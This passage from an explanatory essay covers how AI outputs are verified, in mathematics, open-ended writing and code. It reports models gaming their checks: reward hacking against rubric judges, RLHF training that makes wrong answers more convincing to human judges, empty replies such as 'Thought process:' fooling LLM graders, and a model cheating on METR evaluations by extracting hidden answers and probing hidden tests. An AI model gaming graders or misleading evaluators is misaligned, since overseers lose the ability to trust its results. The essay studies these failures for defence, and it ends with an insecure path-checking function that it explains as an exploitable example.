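The first of these is missing from Wei's list, and it matters for tasks that have clear results but can't be repeated. A company that merges with a rival will find out whether its profits rise, but it can't undo the merger and try different terms. Karpathy expects AI to improve at such tasks only by imitating people or by generalizing from tasks it can practise. He thinks this explains why language models are so uneven, improving rapidly in mathematics and programming and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

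### Evidence for the law

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. Progress in mathematics fits this pattern well. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers were studying how to get models to solve school-level word problems correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open for decades.

But benchmarks are a biased sample of tasks. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure progress on checkable tasks, they will mostly observe it there, even if AI is improving just as fast on other tasks. Testing the law requires a comparison with tasks that are hard to check, and progress on those is the hardest to measure.

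There is some evidence from outside the usual benchmarks. Motwani and colleagues cite research which finds that the performance gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as developers have used more reinforcement learning. They also cite an estimate that 56% of real use of language models involves open-ended tasks such as writing and advice. If that estimate is right, the slower progress on these tasks is not simply due to a lack of demand. But companies may put more effort into programming because a good programming assistant earns them more than a good storyteller, and the internet is full of programs and worked mathematics for models to learn from. Either factor could make AI better at programming even if checkability made no difference.

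Models also get better at tasks without exact checks, such as writing fiction. When GPT-5.2 compared short stories by different sizes of the Qwen3 model, the version with 4 billion parameters won only 12% of the time against the version with 8 billion and 2% against the one with 14 billion. This is compatible with the first half of the law, which only claims that such tasks are harder to train on, but it counts against the stronger idea that AI will master checkable tasks and leave the rest to people.

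A cleaner experiment would vary only how the code is checked. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same programming problems with the same amount of computation, using test results to reward one and a judge's opinion of the code to reward the other, then compare them on hidden tests.

The way reinforcement learning works gives good support to the weaker claim, that training is much easier when accurate verdicts are easy to get. The prediction that AI will solve every solvable task with such verdicts is more doubtful. If an AI fails to factor the product of two huge primes, a task whose answer is trivial to check, defenders of the law can reply that the task may not be solvable in practice.

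### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

Developers have tried to extend this training to open-ended tasks by having a model judge answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the story has a clear plot structure". A fixed rubric works for a while. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories this way, its scores from the judge kept climbing, but after a few hundred steps the stories stopped improving in comparisons with those of the original model. (The model had learned to please the judge, a problem that developers call reward hacking.)

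They first checked whether the model could recognize its better stories. It wrote several for each prompt, compared every pair and picked the overall winner. According to GPT-5.2, the chosen stories were better on average than single attempts, and more so when the model had more stories to choose from. Their training method, Rubric Curriculum RL, uses this ability as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
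2. A frozen copy of the model from before training compares the answers in pairs on one criterion.
3. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. After every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

The judge only has to pick the better of two stories, which is easier than scoring each one consistently. Comparisons also still provide a signal once all the stories are good enough to earn top marks. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, the model's stories got worse overall after about that point, even though they kept improving on that criterion.

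Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This result matters most because the annotators were independent of the judge used in training. On one benchmark of short fiction, the trained model beat the original 74% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. It kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps, but still won only 28% of the time against the larger, untrained 14-billion-parameter model.

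It's less clear that adding the criteria gradually made the difference. The model won nearly as often on the same benchmark, 70% of the time, when training used pairwise comparisons and all the criteria from the start. The order of the criteria also mattered on a second writing benchmark, where three other orders gave win rates against the original model of 51% (almost no improvement), 62% and 72%.

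For health advice, the pattern was reversed. The full method raised the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Gradual criteria with ordinary scores raised it by 13.4%, so comparing answers in pairs added little. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the health criteria being easier to verify. A judge can score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without comparing it to another answer.

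The researchers present the method as self-improvement without new data, human annotations or a stronger judge. But people wrote the criteria, which brings in outside information about what makes a good answer. For the health experiment, the researchers based the 13 criteria on HealthBench's grading rubrics, so part of that gain may come from telling the model what scores well on the benchmark.

Writing a rubric, like writing an answer key, is preparation that makes each verdict take less work. However, a story can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be dull, whereas an answer key settles whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. The method also requires many comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for every prompt, and doubling the number of answers would roughly quadruple that.

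## Optimizing against a judge and producing convincing wrong answers

A judge's accuracy depends on which answers it evaluates. Suppose a judge accepts every convincing answer, and that out of every 1,000 answers a model produces, 10 are convincing and right and 1 is convincing but wrong. Then 10 of the 11 accepted answers are right. Developers then train the model to produce answers the judge accepts. If training raises the number of convincing wrong answers to 20 per 1,000 while the number of convincing right answers stays at 10, only a third of the accepted answers are right.

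The judge's standard stays the same during training, but the model's answers change, so a test done before training measures the judge's accuracy only on the answers the model gave then. The ceiling on repeated sampling likewise applies to a generator that stays the same. Training usually makes convincing right answers more common as well as convincing wrong ones, so the outcome depends on which increase faster.

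### Counting the proposals that look good

In the online discussion of Leike's post about a minimal viable product for alignment, one commenter argued that convincing work would nearly always be bad. Among all possible ten-page documents, the commenter expected good alignment proposals to be exponentially rarer than ones a human evaluator would merely consider good, because they must also meet a further, complicated requirement. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising proposal picked at random has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working, and selecting harder for appearance doesn't improve those odds.

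Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that nearly all human writing that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true. He also objected that the conclusion would hold for any evaluators who weren't almost perfect. Others answered that human authors differ from an AI trained for approval, because people can examine how they reached their proposals, and their mistakes are usually honest ones that nobody has selected for persuasiveness.

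Authors don't pick at random from all convincing documents, so the count doesn't settle the matter. A careful researcher's proposals come from a tiny part of that set, where good ones are far more common. But the argument shows that a judge's approval is only part of the reason to trust a proposal. The rest is how the author came to write it, and training for approval can change that process.

The length of the evaluation also matters. Christiano thinks that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. With long evaluations and well-informed critics, he expects good work to become easier quite quickly, depending on the kind of work. Training usually relies on short evaluations or on models that imitate them.

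### How far a score can rise before quality falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these comparisons and optimized GPT-3 models to score highly on the proxies.

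The true reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. This is overoptimization. To measure how hard they had optimized, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new generator's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer of rank u wins if the other n − 1 samples all rank lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the formula. The divergence is 0 for one sample, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000.

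If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward R under best-of-n followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at 0.8 with about 150 samples and falls to 0.53 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

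The fall requires a proxy that is systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary ones, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length makes them worse. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if half the variation in its scores were bell-curve noise, half of any gain in score would still be real.

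Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws improves only with the square root of log M. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

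√min(log M, K),

where K is the divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so developers can use twice the divergence, but the true gain rises by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, although for the smallest proxies a curve in log M fitted about equally well.

Both studies used a reward model in place of people, so neither covers mistakes in human judgments. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

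### Training that misled people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes.
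- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Judges had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The 35 reading judges were experienced readers, and the 10 programming judges were students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

Rewards were automated during training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

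| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it missed. The judges also spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. In the reading task, these answers contained more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far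 less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and raised a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the reading task, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

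They reran the version with general preferences. With the original setup, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore also depended on the older model or the prompts.

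According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges often can't check everything either. That reply fairly supports a narrower claim, that training against a judge who lacks the relevant facts can teach a model to mislead. The reading results are weak evidence that training also teaches a model to mislead when it and the judge both have the facts. The programming result has held up better, but partly because nobody has rerun it, and Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were also cut off. They did not repeat any of the tests with human judges.

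### Empty answers that model judges accept

Model judges can accept replies that contain no answer at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with. The researchers then gave such replies to other judges. On questions from many subjects, these were the shares of questions for which each judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer:

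| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% |

All these judges are old, and the rates for the last two were already low. But low rates on known tricks don't mean that other tricks would fail. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that satisfy a checker in reasoning tasks without doing the reasoning it was supposed to test. For instance, if the task were to find a general rule behind some examples, a "rule" that just listed the examples would match them all.

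A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model produces an answer that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that only 19 of 174,760 answers from an untrained model, about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 known patterns of exploitation. That is too few to show up in the judge's measured accuracy, but if the judge rewards one of these answers, training makes the model produce more like it. Testing the judge alone therefore doesn't show which of its flaws a model will exploit.

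### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

The same problem can spoil tests of how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

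| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of the three resulting estimates would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR considers none of them robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating went undetected.

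METR did not establish why the model cheated, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often it cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Defences and their limits

Developers can refresh the verifier by collecting new verdicts on the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd·log k to the true reward, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add up. Refreshing can work well once someone has noticed the problem. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led a model judge to wrongly accept them. An extra check on style stopped this. Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on 20,000 empty openings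 labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted the tricks at most 0.2% of the time on the questions in the table, but up to about 5% of the time on another set. If the answers fool the people who provide the new verdicts, however, the refreshed verifier will learn those people's mistakes.

Another defence is to optimize less, by sampling fewer answers, stopping training early or penalizing divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. Developers need some measure of true quality to choose when to stop. Even a small divergence can be unsafe. Raising the share of wrong and convincing answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 requires a divergence of only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers.

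A stronger check that plays no part in training can show when score and quality diverge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the rubric criteria for medical answers, by the panel's majority verdict. Among the criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. On HealthBench, the model lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, but this loss did not show in the training judge's scores.

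With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But when judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before training, even though the rubric scores had risen. The answers after training were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A held-out panel applying the same rubric would have missed this, so the check has to differ from the training judge in its criteria as well as its strength.

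Developers also have to avoid using the check to choose which model to release. If they train 50 versions and release the one the panel rates highest, they are running best-of-50 selection against the panel.

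## Checking mathematical proofs and other results that people cannot follow

A mathematical proof can convince its readers and still be wrong, even when nobody has optimized it to convince them. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and formulas, and leave out steps that they expect a specialist to supply. Journals usually ask one or more specialists to referee a proof. The referee fills in the omitted steps and tries to refute the lemmas, the intermediate claims on which the main result rests. For instance, she can disprove a lemma that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² by setting x = 0, which gives 1 on one side and −1 on the other. The referee usually trusts results from other papers.

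Checking a proof can take far less work than discovering it, because the referee reads only the argument that worked, while the author may have spent years on failed approaches. But a referee can fill a gap with the same plausible assumption that misled the author, and she won't see a mistake in a paper that the author only cites.

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kempe coloured all of the map except one country, then freed a colour for that country by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. If the last country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but making the first can spoil the second. Heawood gave a map on which this happens, so other mathematicians could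 confirm the flaw far more easily than they could have found it. (The theorem is true, but the first accepted proof came only in 1976 and needed a computer.)

Most mistakes in published proofs are probably less serious. Axiom Math recently translated the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, into a form a computer can check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But specialists had relied on this theorem for decades, so its proof is a poor guide to how often a new paper contains a fatal error.

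### Models as graders of olympiad proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had human experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%, although they usually claimed to have solved the problem. Models that graded the same proofs gave far more points than the experts did. By the end of that year, DeepSeekMath-V2 was far better at writing olympiad proofs.

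*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models find mistakes in such proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and the researchers kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked every step. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

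Annotators took 90 minutes on average to mark a machine's proof, even though they had the official solution, and reviewing the marks took another 63 minutes. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad also have an average of 90 minutes to write each proof, since they get four and a half hours for three problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write its solutions.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. These are the results for five of them:

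| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this.

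GPT-5's verdicts on whole solutions were useful for filtering. Its published rates correspond to accepting 36 of the 42 fully correct solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so keeping only the solutions it accepted would have raised the share of correct ones from 21% to 78%. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but located the first mistake in only about 68% of them. The models that Saunders and colleagues tested on summaries had a similar limitation, in that they could often detect a flaw without being able to identify it.

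The average quality of gpt-oss-20B's verdicts rose considerably when it reasoned for longer about each solution, but taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than using a single quick verdict.

### Right verdicts and right steps

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether verifying a proof is easier than writing it. They had each of the three models that had written solutions judge its own. For each problem, they compared the solve rate (the share of steps that people marked as right) with the verification rate (the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched people's). The verification rate was higher for all but a few problems, which they took as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not have to be as capable as the best generators.

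The two rates are not comparable, because a judge who accepts every step without reading it agrees with people on exactly the steps that are right. Its verification rate therefore equals the solve rate. In general, if s is the solve rate, t the share of right steps that the judge accepts and r the share of wrong steps that it rejects, the verification rate is

st + (1 − s)r,

which is higher than s whenever r is higher than s(1 − t)/(1 − s). With a solve rate of 58% and a judge that accepts 95% of right steps, rejecting 7% of the wrong ones is enough. Across all the solutions, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts matched people's for 61% of the steps, which is above the 58% that were right, although it missed nine out of ten wrong steps.

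The marking rule distorts the comparison further because one early mistake makes every later step that depends on it wrong. This lowers the solve rate, and it lets a judge who notices the mistake reject those later steps without examining them.

The rise from 21% to 78% is better evidence that GPT-5 judges proofs well, because accepting everything would have produced no gain. But Pandit and colleagues also found that the models that caught few mistakes were roughly the ones worst at solving hard problems. Judging proofs may therefore require much of the same skill as solving problems.

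### Research proofs in 2026

Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI tried all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had taught them how difficult checking can be. The models made mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make.

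That is a problem for refereeing, because a referee has limited time and will look hardest at the steps where a competent person might go wrong. She may not be looking for elementary errors from a model that writes fluently about advanced mathematics. The organizers planned to pay anonymous mathematicians to review the second round.

### What a computer checks in a formal proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every inference follows one of a fixed set of rules. People or AI systems can find the proof by any method, since the kernel will reject a bad inference. The user still has to check that the proof adds no extra assumptions and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword,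 which leaves a step unproved.

A kernel is about as close as anyone has come to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. But it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to judge whether the statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so "for every natural number n, n − (n + 1) = 0" is a theorem, though most readers would think it false. The reader has to check the definitions the statement relies on as well as the statement itself.

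Formal proof used to take too much human labour for most research. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Experts accepted the result, though they had found many errors in Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks that May. In November, Anthropic said that formalizing the Fermat proof now took 30 hours.

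### Checked and understood

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. Specialists understand the proof in outline and rely on the computer for the details.

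Another theorem concerns colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has only one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Any colouring that works is a short certificate for the first half of the result. The second half is a claim about every colouring, and its proof is 200 terabytes long. A person reading 2,000 characters a minute would need about 190,000 years to read it.

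A computer has checked that proof too, but it consists of an enormous number of cases, and reading them wouldn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular. People can be almost certain that the theorem is true without understanding why. That certainty is enough if they only want to know whether a colouring exists, but it helps much less if they want to know what would happen with three colours.

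### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is harder to state than the Kepler conjecture or the colouring theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five physicists examined the claim. The Lean proof ran to about a million lines. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages, and the committee did not claim to understand it fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

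The physicists concentrated on whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the proof establishes the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

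That didn't end the argument. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak-existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties, and says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The disagreement is about what a prose description requires, so running Lean again can't resolve it.

### Whether the written proof is the one that passed

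Even if the formal theorem is the right one, its formal proof may use a different argument from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that used the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof passed. A user who looked only at the result might think the written proof was sound.

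They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI had announced in September that solutions can blow up in finite time, and released both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

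Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the theorem holds, but a mathematician who reuses the lemma with four derivatives relies on a result the cited Lean code doesn't prove.

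Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's halting example, this result applies to a method that must handle every possible text. A specialist may still be able to compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. According to the article, most of the published results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

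Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results had Lean proofs, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42% of the main results. OpenAI may have added some Lean proofs after the release. One result with a Lean proof was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimization problems are hard to find. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

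The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news about problems in published research, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had used. Those two failed because they relied on a result from elsewhere, the kind of step that a referee usually takes on trust.

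According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems in the manuscripts, so the corrections are not evidence of independent checking. The 17 manuscripts with problems are 2.4% of the 722 papers, but they are only the ones found on the first day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expected more errors.

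Outside readers found the manuscripts hard to follow. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. He quoted the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one of the paper's central constructions was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text.

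Asking a model for a verdict is less helpful. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the results, called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". That might be correct, but verifiers also tend to reject right answers to problems they can't solve themselves.

People must check the results that have no Lean proofs. Suppose a specialist needs two weeks to referee one group of results, and 58% of the 372 groups have no Lean proof. Checking those groups would take one person more than eight years, whereas the model needed about three hours for each result. Solving the problem herself might have taken the specialist years, so checking can be much easier than discovery for a mathematician but still much slower than discovery by the model.

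A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company did not seem to acknowledge in its first announcement.

### Moves and forecasts

Some answers come with no proof. When a chess program recommends a surprising move, people usually can't prove that it is best, because they would have to work through too many continuations. They can only play it and see what happens, and one game is little evidence. If a move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, and there are no draws, it takes about 2,500 games before the expected gain is twice the standard error.

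Forecasts raise the same difficulty. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been unlucky, but if only 60 of 100 such events happen, she was overconfident. Checking her this way takes many comparable forecasts, and if the events are thirty years away, nobody can do it until then.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere investigated whether people could learn the ideas behind such moves. They extracted concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept the concepts that seemed new to human chess and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's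 moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it shows that the players learned to predict the program's choices, but the reason to think those choices were good is that AlphaZero wins. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could never learn.

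### Checks that work without following the reasoning

When the claim is exact, people can rely on a formal proof that nobody can read, as long as they can read the theorem. They can also test the definitions. If someone has defined "prime" correctly in Lean, it should be possible to prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not. The Yang–Mills committee's additional tests checked a far more complicated definition in a similar way. Such tests can miss a subtle mistake, but passing them doesn't depend on how persuasive the written proof is.

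If someone can test the answer directly, as with a graph colouring or a matrix product, it doesn't matter where the answer came from. For game moves and forecasts, a record of outcomes can justify trust in similar cases. That record is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar case, or about a system that has a reason to behave differently when the stakes are high.

None of this helps much with an AI's plan for a single, irreversible decision, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild to wipe out a disease. There is no exact theorem to prove, nobody can repeat the decision, and people would discover a mistake only after it had done harm. They can test some of the plan's assumptions, for example in a laboratory. For the rest, they have to follow the reasoning or decide without knowing whether it is sound.

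## Judging code for correctness and security

Someone who judges a program may want to know whether it passes certain tests, whether it does what its user wanted, or whether an attacker could exploit it. The answers can differ for the same code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses files outside the folder "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the path started with the right characters. A function of this kind might look like this:

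    def open_safe(path):
        full = os.path.abspath(path)
        if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
            raise ValueError("not allowed")
        return open(full)

Suppose the function is tested on two paths, "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/etc/passwd". It opens the first file and refuses to open the second, so it passes. The function does what the user wants if she only needs to read her notes, but not if she also wants to edit them, because Python opens files read-only by default. An attacker can exploit it in either case. The function opens "/safedir-old/payroll.txt" because that path also starts with "/safedir". An attacker who can place a link inside "/safedir" can also make the function open a file elsewhere by pointing the link at it.

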